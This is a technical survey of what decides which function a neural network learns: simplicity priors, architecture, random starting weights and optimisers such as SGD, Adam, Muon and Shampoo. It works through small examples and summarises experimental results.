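The two models also learned from different examples. They worked on the same tasks, but fine-tuning used expert answers, each given in a single turn, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts, including its errors, along with messages from a checking program and chances to try again. Chu and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by fine-tuning on imperfect attempts that included errors and checking messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that fine-tuning itself, not its data, caused the drop. However, they tested only the text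 version of the card game and used a fixed set of attempts, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones as the model changes.

Reinforcement learning helped more when the model could try again. With the same total computation, it improved performance under the new card rule by 0.48 percentage points with one checking step and by 5.99 points with ten. It failed when the model had no initial fine-tuning, because the answers were too disorganised to score, and it could not restore performance under the new rule after extreme fine-tuning had destroyed it.

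Later work attributes more of the difference to the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning tends to generalise better, but tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for fine-tuning. It also notes that relatively small models can reason better after fine-tuning on another model's answers than after reinforcement learning. An experiment to isolate the effect of the objective would have to give both methods the same attempts in the same order, which Chu and colleagues did not do.

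## Preferences built into the model: simplicity and architecture

A prior can describe a learner's inductive bias. It gives each function a weight before the learner sees any data, and the weights add up to 1. A function here is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input, such as one of the 256 labellings of the oatmeal bowls.

### Learning as deletion

If the training labels contain no errors, Bayes' rule takes a very simple form. For a training set $S$,

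$$P(f\mid S)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }S}P(g)} & \text{if } f \text{ fits } S\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each training example rules out the functions that get it wrong. Dividing the remaining functions' weights by their total makes them add up to 1 again, but keeps the ratio between any two of them the same as before training.

A common prior favours functions with short descriptions. A function's description length $L$ is the number of bits needed to write it down in some language. The prior gives the function a weight proportional to $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

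The result depends on the language. "Tasty if hot" and "tasty if at least two features hold" both fit the five oatmeal tastings. Suppose learner A's language has short words for single features, learner B's has a short word for "at least two", and every other rule that fits the tastings is too long to matter.

| Rule | Length for A | Weight for A after the tastings | Length for B | Weight for B after the tastings |
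|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasty if hot | 10 bits | 0.8 | 12 bits | 0.2 |
| Tasty if at least two features hold | 12 bits | 0.2 | 10 bits | 0.8 |

The weights come from $2^{-10}/(2^{-10}+2^{-12})=4/5$. They depend only on the two-bit difference in length, so lengths of 1,000 and 1,002 bits would give the same result. A gives one rule a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and B does the reverse. For a bowl that is hot but neither bright nor smelly, A gives "tasty" a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.2. If each has to name the more likely label, they disagree on every bowl where the rules give different labels.

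A learner might instead pick one rule at random according to these weights. A and B would then pick different rules 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). Two copies of A would differ 32% of the time ($2\times0.8\times0.2$), purely by chance.

### When the differences fade

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed writing hypotheses as computer programs, the most general language available. Solomonoff induction weights every program for a universal computer by $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length in bits. It then drops the programs that contradict the data and predicts with the rest. No computer can carry this out exactly, but it serves as an ideal.

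Programmers can choose among many universal languages, and the choice changes the weights. There is a limit to the change, though. Anyone who has an interpreter for language B, written in language A, can run every B program in A by putting the interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, then for every string of data $x$

$$K_A(x)\le K_B(x)+c ,$$

where $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the Kolmogorov complexities of $x$ in the two languages. The constant $c$ does not depend on $x$. This is a weak guarantee for short descriptions: an interpreter of 1,000 bits allows two weights to differ by a factor of $2^{1000}$.

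The constant is more useful for long sequences of predictions. If a learner gives the true hypothesis weight $w$, it gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least $w$ times the true probability. Its total log loss, over any number of predictions, therefore exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. In the oatmeal example, suppose "tasty if hot" is true. On the first bowl where the rules disagree, A's log loss is $\log_2(1/0.8)=0.32$ bits and B's is $\log_2(1/0.2)=2.32$ bits. After that, both give the true rule all the weight and make no more errors. B's total loss is exactly 2 bits more than A's, which is the difference in length between the two descriptions.

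A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 gives a more general condition for agreement. Take two probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, over infinite sequences of observations. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the condition as absolute continuity, written $P\ll Q$: every event to which $Q$ gives probability zero must also have probability zero under $P$. If this holds, then with $P$-probability 1

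$$\sup_{D}\big|P(D\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)-Q(D\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\big|\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

The largest gap between their probabilities for any event $D$, including events that stretch over the whole future, shrinks to zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* notes that if the condition holds in both directions, the conclusion holds under both people's probabilities.

Suppose Rosa thinks there is a 90% chance that a coin is fair and a 10% chance that it is biased to land heads 70% of the time. Karl reverses these probabilities. At first, Rosa gives heads a probability of 52% and Karl gives it 68%. They then see 70 heads in 100 tosses. This result is about 3,700 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, so Rosa becomes 99.8% sure that the coin is biased and Karl more than 99.99% sure. Both now give heads a probability of 70%, to the nearest percent. Someone who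 began completely certain that the coin was fair would still say 50%, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a Bayesian learner meets the condition if it gives the true distribution any positive weight. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) presents merging as an answer to objections to Solomonoff induction, on the grounds that agreement between observers is arguably the best available proxy for objectivity.

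But merging concerns only the stream of observations that both learners receive. Suppose the cook only ever serves the five kinds of bowl already tasted. A and B then predict every serving correctly, so their predictions about the stream have merged completely. Their weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, because no bowl has contradicted either rule, and more servings of the same kinds would not change them. The bound on log loss doesn't guarantee agreement on other bowls either, since it counts only the losses on cases that come up. If the cook later serves a bowl that is hot but neither bright nor smelly, the learners will disagree about it as much as they did after the fifth tasting.

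### Random weights and simple functions

Nobody writes a prior over functions into a neural network. But anyone who chooses an architecture (the number of layers, their width and how they connect) and a way of drawing the starting weights creates one. The parameter-function map takes a setting $\theta$ of all the weights to the function $f_\theta$ that the network then computes. The prior probability of a function is the chance that randomly drawn weights produce it:

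$$P(f)=\Pr_{\theta}\big[f_\theta=f\big].$$

A single artificial neuron with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), answers "yes" when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0$. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Of these, 12 produce the function "always no" and 4 produce "always yes". The remaining 11 each produce a different function, such as "yes if both inputs are yes". The two constant functions are only 2 of the 16 possible functions on two inputs, but they account for 59% of the settings.

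In larger networks the imbalance becomes enormous. Earlier experiments had found that the probability of a function falls off roughly exponentially with its complexity,

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde K$ measures how far a standard compression method can shorten the function's list of outputs, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the network. This has the same form as weighting functions by $2^{-L}$, although nobody designed the networks to have it.

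In practice, developers train a network with an optimiser, usually a version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions that SGD finds with those that would be found by drawing random weights until a set fits the data.

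In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained it from a million random starts, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly, and treated its answers on 100 test images as the function it had learned. Sampling random weights until some fit all 10,000 images is infeasible, so for comparison they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process that approximates very wide random networks fitted to the same data.

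There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to label the test images. A few tens of these labellings accounted for 90% of the trained networks, and the same few tens accounted for 90% of the Bayesian samples. The two methods shared 913 labellings, which made up 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under Bayesian sampling. A labelling's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. By the bound on disagreement, two SGD-trained networks would differ on at most 3.8% of the test images on average.

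The match between the trained networks' probabilities and the Bayesian ones also held for other optimisers, images of clothing and film reviews, though somewhat less closely in places. Changing the architecture shifted both sets of probabilities together. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the most accurate function in both. The researchers concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training starts, and that the optimiser makes smaller adjustments. The evidence comes from wide networks on two-class problems. The test sets had at most 100 cases because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the size of the test set.

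### Weakening the preference

A correlation between prior and result does not prove that the preference for simplicity causes good predictions, so testing this requires changing the preference. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do so. In networks built from tanh, an S-shaped unit, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions.

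They used functions of seven yes/no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}\approx3\times10^{38}$ possible functions. Their networks had ten layers and learned from 64 of the combinations, then predicted the outputs for the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set. They compared networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 with networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 8.

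The networks that started with a standard deviation of 8 still had a huge preference for simplicity, with the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But they predicted much worse on simple targets than the networks that started at 1, and over 1,000 runs they typically settled on functions more complex than the target. This is because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so a prior has to fall about as fast as $2^{-K}$ to stop complex functions from dominating. At a standard deviation of 1, the fall in the prior nearly cancelled the growth in the number of functions, and random networks produced functions of every complexity about equally often, whereas at 8 they mostly produced complex ones.

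Training data then narrow the choice, because a function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs fits all $m$ random examples with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, its chance of fitting 64 examples is about 1 in 850, enough to offset the advantage of a description nearly 10 bits shorter. Multiplying the prior by these probabilities predicted fairly well the complexity of the functions that trained networks found.

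The advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. Results were similar for handwritten digits and small photographs. A wider spread of starting weights made predictions worse, and the gap narrowed when the researchers randomized some of the training labels.

### Simple for which model?

These experiments measure simplicity in particular ways, and other measures can rank the same functions differently. For example, parity outputs "yes" when an odd number of its inputs are "yes". A short program can compute it for any number of inputs. But a language that allows only lists of alternatives, each a combination of inputs joined by "and", needs $2^{n-1}$ alternatives for $n$ inputs. For seven inputs that is 64, as many as any function can require. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*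 (Mingard, 2025) proves that one simplified type of network corresponds exactly to such lists. The network's prior probability for a function falls exponentially with the length of the function's shortest list. It fails to learn functions that need long lists, so parity is complex for this network even though a short program can compute it.

A function that many weight settings can produce is not necessarily simple. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a forum post, makes this argument against a theory that explains a model's preferences by the redundancy of its parameters. The post describes a learner that fits curves with 15 parameters where five would do, and argues that the spare parameters can favour a complicated curve over a simpler one through the same point. A commenter doubted the details of the example but accepted that such learners exist. He replied that the theory measures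 how hard a function is to represent with a particular model's parameters, not the length of a program for it. Both sides therefore agree that redundancy leads to simplicity in the everyday sense only if the architecture makes it so. The post says that neural networks meet this condition, and cites the finding that random weights favour simple functions.

A further objection is that a learner may never find the function its prior favours. In Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*| 

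the three authors debate whether training a network amounts to a rough form of Solomonoff induction. Dmitry argues that what SGD can reach matters more than the prior. SGD moves in small steps, so a chain of gradual improvements has to lead from the starting weights to the solution. For parity no such chain leads to the most compact solution, although a network that has learned other skills may solve the problem by a longer route. Lucius, who proposed the comparison, agrees and calls it a deliberately simplified picture.

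Mingard's thesis also narrows the earlier claim, finding that SGD approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks but that the approximation fails when networks learn new features during training. So the prior seems to explain why trained networks avoid the vast majority of bad functions that fit their data, but it predicts much less reliably which of two fairly simple functions a network will learn.

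### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a choice of exactly this kind. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data:

- **Counting:** accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** accept it only if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

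Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like "(())()", and half satisfied neither, like "(()((". The 1,000 out-of-distribution strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were badly nested, like "))((". Li and colleagues scored answers by the nesting rule, so a model that only counts would accept all of these strings and score 0%, while a model that checks nesting would reject them all and score 100%.

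The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer (the parts of a transformer that set how much one position draws on others), and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each combination, the researchers trained 15 models, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. Every model was trained on the same 200,000 distinct strings five times and reached at least 99% accuracy on strings from the training distribution.

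Outside the distribution, the models formed clusters. One cluster counted and another mostly followed nesting. A third accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, which gave about 55% accuracy. The depth of the model strongly affected which behaviour it learned:

| Layers (90 models each) | Counted on every test string | Went by the first bracket | At least 90% by nesting |
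|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Many models fell between these categories, and only three rejected every test string. Two-layer models showed a stronger preference for nesting than three-layer models, so the preference did not steadily increase with depth. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference. The LSTMs in the study, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, all scored above 60%, and none learned to count.

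The first-bracket rule cannot explain the models' success in training, because it gets half of the unacceptable training strings wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to override it on familiar strings but fall back on it for unfamiliar ones. All 18 models that used it had one layer and no weight decay. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay counted brackets instead.

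Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards the counting rule but two-layer models towards the nesting rule. Because weight decay penalises large weights, it may favour simpler rules. If it does, these results are hard to reconcile with a single ranking of rules by simplicity that holds for every network.

Changing only the random starting weights, or only the random order of the data, often changed out-of-distribution accuracy by 10 percentage points or more, and in extreme cases by more than 90. Depth and weight decay therefore affected how likely a model was to learn each rule, much as a prior would, but in many settings they did not determine which rule it learned.

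Li and colleagues also looked for signs of the rule inside the models, using only in-distribution strings. Some attention heads tracked the positions at which closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings, but 32% of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head. Depth, width and weight decay predicted whether a model would reject them even better than the heads did for settings the researchers had already sampled. For new settings, they predicted it little better than chance, while the heads still helped.

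These heads did not always cause the behaviour they were associated with. When the researchers made attention uniform, so that the heads could no longer track anything, models with one type of head followed nesting less, but models with another type followed it more. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

A second experiment used 79 larger transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that turned English statements into questions. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always produced the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

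All 79 models had perfect in-distribution accuracy and differed essentially only in their random seeds, yet they split into a cluster for each rule. The published figures imply that 53 of them gave the main auxiliary an average probability above one half on the new sentences, while 26 did not. Because the architecture was fixed, every model had the same prior, so the prior can explain the proportions but not which model learned which rule. Both tasks are artificial, and Li and colleagues expect chance to matter less in larger models, though not to disappear.

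### Texture and shape

Image recognition is a less artificial example. A photograph of a cat shows both the animal's outline and the texture of its fur, and a network can often use either to identify it. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with altered pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They tested convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small patches of the image, and counted how many of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape.

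Four networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs differed in how often they classified images by shape rather than texture: 42.9% of the time for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Architecture made some difference, but training data could make a larger one. When ResNet-50 was trained on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, its rate rose to about 81%.

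Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, similarly found that changing how training crops and distorts the photographs had large effects on the preference for texture over shape, while architecture had small but significant ones. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a shape preference of 87% for a very large transformer. That model was also trained on far more images, so the result does not isolate the effect of architecture.

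Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that forcing a choice between two clues in the altered pictures does not show how much a network needs either. They removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured how much accuracy fell. By this test, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline rather than the whole figure, and newer architectures and training methods reduced that reliance. The original networks do classify the altered pictures by texture, but these results cast doubt on the claim that convolutional architecture makes a network depend on texture.

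## How the optimiser chooses among perfect fits

Suppose a learner predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and has a single training example, the input (1, 2) with target 5. Any weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ fit the example perfectly, so the solutions with zero loss form a line. Which point on this line the learner reaches depends on its optimiser.

### One example, three answers

Start both weights at zero and use the loss $\tfrac12 r^2$, where $r=5-w_1-2w_2$ is the amount by which the prediction falls short. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight:

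$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=-r,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=-2r .$$

The second slope is always twice the first. Three simple optimisers use these slopes differently:

- **Gradient descent** changes each weight in proportion to its slope. The second weight always moves twice as far as the first, so the weights have the form $(a,2a)$. They fit when $a+4a=5$, which gives (1, 2).
- **Coordinate descent**, in its greedy version, changes only the weight with the steepest slope. That is always the second one, so it stops when $2w_2=5$, at (0, 2.5).
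- **Sign descent** moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the slope. The weights have the form $(a,a)$ and fit when $3a=5$, at (5/3, 5/3). Its steps have to shrink near the end, or it overshoots.

| Optimiser | Final weights | Sum of sizes | Length | Largest weight | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 3 | **2.24** | 2 | 1 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | **2.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
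| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 3.33 | 2.36 | **1.67** | 1.67 |

The bold figures are the smallest possible for any perfect fit. Each optimiser found the smallest solution, but by a different measure of size.

### What mathematicians have proved

For gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, this holds in every linear regression that has a perfect fit. The gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain such a sum. Any other perfect fit has the form $w+v$, where $v$ gives zero on every training input. That puts $v$ at right angles to $w$, so

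$$\|w+v\|^2=\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2\ge\|w\|^2 ,$$

and $w$ is the perfect fit with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest length. With several examples, coordinate and sign descent can lose the corresponding property. If the weights start somewhere other than zero, gradient descent finds the perfect fit closest to the start. From (2, −1) it reaches (3, 1), and it then predicts 3 for the input (1, 0).

Classification works a little differently. Logistic loss, the two-class form of log loss, never reaches zero. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. Soudry and colleagues proved that under gradient descent this direction tends to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training example:

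$$\max_{\|w\|=1}\;\min_i\; y_i\,(w\cdot x_i),\qquad y_i=\pm1 .$$

An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident about it, so the examples nearest the boundary eventually determine the direction. The remaining error in the direction shrinks very slowly, roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so practical training can stop well short of the limit.

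If the only training example is (1, 2), labelled "yes", and the boundary has to pass through zero, our three optimisers head in the directions (1, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These directions give the input (3, −1) scores of 1, −1 and 2, so coordinate descent answers "no" and the other two answer "yes".

The result also depends on how the model combines its weights. For example, a model might have to fill in a table with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?). If gradient descent adjusts the entries directly, it never changes the missing one, which stays at its starting value of zero. But if the table is the product of two matrices and gradient descent adjusts those, starting from very small values, the missing entry approaches 4, the value that would make the second row twice the first.

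Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and its rank is the number of patterns it needs. The completed table has rank 1. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent from a small start minimises the sum of the singular values, and proved this for a restricted class of problems. Later work refuted the general conjecture and gave evidence that, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, gradient descent behaves like a procedure that adds one pattern at a time until it fits the data.

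A similar change affects the original problem. Build each weight as $w_i=p_i^2-q_i^2$ and start every $p$ and $q$ at the same value $\alpha$. The model can express exactly the same functions as before. But each $p$ and $q$ now changes in proportion to its own size, and with very small steps the weights are

$$w_1=2\alpha^2\sinh(k),\qquad w_2=2\alpha^2\sinh(2k),$$

where $k$ grows until the example fits. When $\alpha=0.01$, the second weight leaves the first far behind and training ends near (0.016, 2.49), almost the answer that coordinate descent gave. When $\alpha=10$, it ends very close to (1, 2).

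Much less is certain about deep networks with nonlinear units. The most general margin result covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. If gradient descent with very small steps makes the classification loss low enough, the direction of the weights converges to one that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum margin. That direction may not maximise the margin even locally. The result also does not cover networks with skip connections, such as transformers.

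In regression, the optimiser's choice is harder still to describe. Even for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, there is no exact measure of size that gradient descent always minimises. For practical deep networks, the idea that optimisers prefer small or low-rank solutions rests on experiments.

### Weight decay, learning rate and batch size

Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. In the one-example problem, gradient descent then ends at

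$$w=\frac{5}{5+\lambda}\,(1,2)$$

whatever the starting point. The fit is no longer perfect, but for small $\lambda$ the weights end close to (1, 2), even from the start that previously led to (3, 1). In nonlinear networks the effect is harder to predict, as the bracket experiment showed when weight decay favoured different rules at different depths.

The learning rate cannot change which fit gradient descent finds in linear regression, provided that it converges, because the loss curves equally at every solution. In other models the curvature varies. Near a minimum with curvature $h$ in its steepest direction, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. The distance shrinks only if

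$$h<\frac{2}{\eta} ,$$

so a large learning rate prevents gradient descent from settling in sharp minima, where the curvature is high.

A model that predicts $abx$ and must output 1 for the input 1 fits perfectly whenever $ab=1$. The curvature at such a fit is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at (1, 1) but about 100 at (10, 0.1). With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, the curvature limit $2/\eta$ is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first pair but not the second. Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature in real networks often rises to about $2/\eta$ during training and then hovers there.

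Batch size is the number of examples used to estimate each gradient, and smaller batches give noisier estimates. In linear regression this noise does not change the final fit, because the gradient from any batch is a weighted sum of training inputs. In deep networks, experiments have linked small batches to flatter minima.

### Do flat minima generalise better?

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that solutions in flat regions should generalise better. In a flat region, the weights can change slightly without raising the training error much, so they take fewer bits to specify and hold less information about the training examples. By the minimum description length principle, such a solution is simpler.

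Many experiments have found that flatter minima correlate with better generalisation. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, cites improvements of up to about 5% from smaller batches. The optimiser SAM, which is designed to find flat regions, offers more direct evidence. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, point out that it has outperformed adding a flatness penalty to the loss.

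The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) show the main difficulty. One minimum is about 50 times as sharp as the other, yet both compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling in 2017 to argue that sharp minima can generalise well. The evidence from batch size is also weaker than it looks. Louis notes that the effects of changing batch size can disappear when researchers adjust the learning rate to match.

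Raw flatness therefore cannot be what makes a network generalise. In networks trained in the usual way, it may still correlate with properties that affect generalisation, and SAM's success suggests that looking for flatness is useful.

### Adam, Muon and Shampoo

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers have judged optimisers too much by their speed. In their view, a network's architecture determines which functions it can express, and the optimiser helps determine which of those training can reach.

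Large networks usually train with Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's slope by the slope's recent typical size. Without the averaging, Adam is sign descent. Shampoo, an approximate second-order method, also accounts for how changing one weight affects the slopes of others. Muon, introduced in 2024, takes the gradient for a whole matrix of weights and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, so weak patterns in the gradient change the weights as much as strong ones.

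Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, using SGD, Adam with weight decay, or Shampoo from identical starting weights. The Shampoo networks finished with the highest average accuracy over the three tasks because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. When the researchers trained on two digits at a time, the Adam network was accurate only on the last pair, while the Shampoo network kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

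Shampoo's internal representation also had a lower effective rank. This measures how many directions the representation really uses:

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big),\qquad q_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of representations. Two equally strong directions give 2, while a 99-to-1 split gives about 1.06. The researchers tuned each optimiser separately and stopped training according to test error, so the networks did not have equal training loss.

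### Rare facts and damaged inputs

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. The model learned the facts about the frequent people almost perfectly with every optimiser. It learned the facts about the rare people best with Muon, followed by Adam and then SGD.

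Using Muon only in the feed-forward layers and the part of attention that passes information on, with Adam elsewhere, recovered most of Muon's advantage. Earlier work had identified these as the places where transformers store facts. Using Muon only in the part of attention that determines where the model attends helped little.

These runs were not matched on loss, and a model further along in training also knows more rare facts. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a separate test, comparing simplified optimisers on a one-layer model across the same range of losses. A fifth of the facts made up 80% of the training data. At similar loss, gradient descent had learned some facts much better than others, while Muon had learned them evenly. Sign descent did well or badly depending on how the researchers encoded the facts. So, at least in this small model, Muon's advantage on rare facts does not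 come only from learning faster.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, tested networks on damaged inputs, such as blurred photographs and text with typing errors. Training with Muon gave the best average results in both image models and both language models, but SGD did slightly better on two of the four types of image damage in the convolutional network.

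The Muon networks also transferred better. The researchers froze each image network and trained only a new final layer for another task, such as recognising flowers or cars. Muon matched or beat the other optimisers in all eight combinations of network and task. Its representations were spread over more directions:

| Average effective rank | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer | 3.39 | 1.86 | 6.88 |
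| Language model | not tested | 11.12 | 16.00 |

Shampoo's lower effective rank was associated with less forgetting, and Muon's higher effective rank with better transfer. These results come from different tasks and need not conflict, but effective rank alone evidently does not indicate how good a representation is.

Ruan and colleagues gave each optimiser the same data and amount of training, but did not train them to the same final loss. However, they proved that in a simplified one-layer problem, Muon has a larger average margin than Adam whenever the two reach the same training loss.

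### Learning everything at once

Muon's even treatment of patterns can also be a disadvantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares Muon with gradient descent in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. When the weights start small, gradient descent learns a pattern of strength $s$ in a time proportional to $1/s$, so it learns strong patterns first. A simplified Muon, called spectral gradient descent, learns all patterns at the same speed and completes each in a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one, while spectral gradient descent takes half as long.

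Learning one pattern at a time can help a network find structure that different tasks share. In one experiment, a network had seven input channels and seven output channels. Each input channel had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to apply the same mapping from numbers to answers whichever channels it used. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output channels.

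Both optimisers fitted the same training pairings perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD generalised out of distribution, giving the right answers for the 35 pairings it had never seen. The hidden layer of the network trained with spectral descent had a much higher effective rank, which suggests that this network had learned the pairings separately.

A small transformer gave a similar result. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was then tested on steps of −2. When trained with SGD, it did almost as well on these as on steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it did poorly.

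Which optimiser does better can also depend on the data. In another experiment, images of handwritten digits each contained an extra pixel whose position revealed the label. By the end of training, the SGD network relied more on the digit and the Muon network more on the pixel. Dragutinović and colleagues then measured the best accuracy each optimiser reached at any point in training when tested on digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel in the training images was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. A bright pixel is a stronger pattern than the digit, so learning the strongest pattern first, as SGD does, becomes a drawback.

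### A second-order effect?

Louis presents the opposing view, that the optimiser and loss function have only second-order effects compared with the prior built into the network. The main evidence is the earlier finding that SGD and Bayesian sampling mostly arrive at the same functions.

Newer support comes from *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the researchers who reported Muon's advantages. The team trained language models of up to 4.5 billion parameters with six optimisers, including Adam and Muon, and compared the models' losses on many batches of new text. After 10,000 steps, the losses of the smallest Adam and Muon models differed by about 0.07 on nearly every batch, so text that was harder for one model was harder for the other by almost the same amount.

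This near-constant gap appeared with every optimiser after about 2,000 steps. It persisted when the researchers changed the learning rate or made moderate changes to the architecture, but not when they changed the training data. Models trained on web text had different patterns of loss from models trained on computer code, even when both used Adam. The gap was also less constant when the researchers tested models trained on web text on research papers or code, though in that test they changed the attention design as well as the optimiser.

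These results make a large optimiser effect on familiar text unlikely, but they do not show that the models make the same predictions. The loss for a batch is an average over many tokens, so it can hide differences on rare ones. Log loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token. Two models might both give the correct word a probability of 0.3, while one gives 0.5 to "cat" and the other to "dog". Their losses would be equal, but their most likely answers would differ. The models' internal representations became less alike during training, while the gap in loss stayed nearly constant.

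The evidence for and against the optimiser's importance mostly concerns different cases. The choice of optimiser seems to matter little on average for in-distribution text, but it can matter a great deal when several rules fit the training data. However, the tasks that show the largest effects are small, and their designers chose them because several rules fit the data.

Louis proposes to settle this by comparing trained networks with Bayesian samples, as in the earlier experiment, across a wide range of architectures, datasets and optimisers. If both consistently produce the same functions with similar probabilities, the prior is the main source of the bias. The test would have to include Muon and networks that learn new features, where the Bayesian approximation is known to be weaker.

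Those probabilities are hard to estimate for large models, but disagreement rates would be easier to measure. Researchers could train several networks with each optimiser on the same data until all reach the same training loss. They could then compare the disagreement between optimisers with the disagreement between two runs of one optimiser, and with the effect of changing the architecture. If changing the optimiser adds little disagreement, even on out-of-distribution cases, Louis is right. None of the comparisons above tests a large language model this way.

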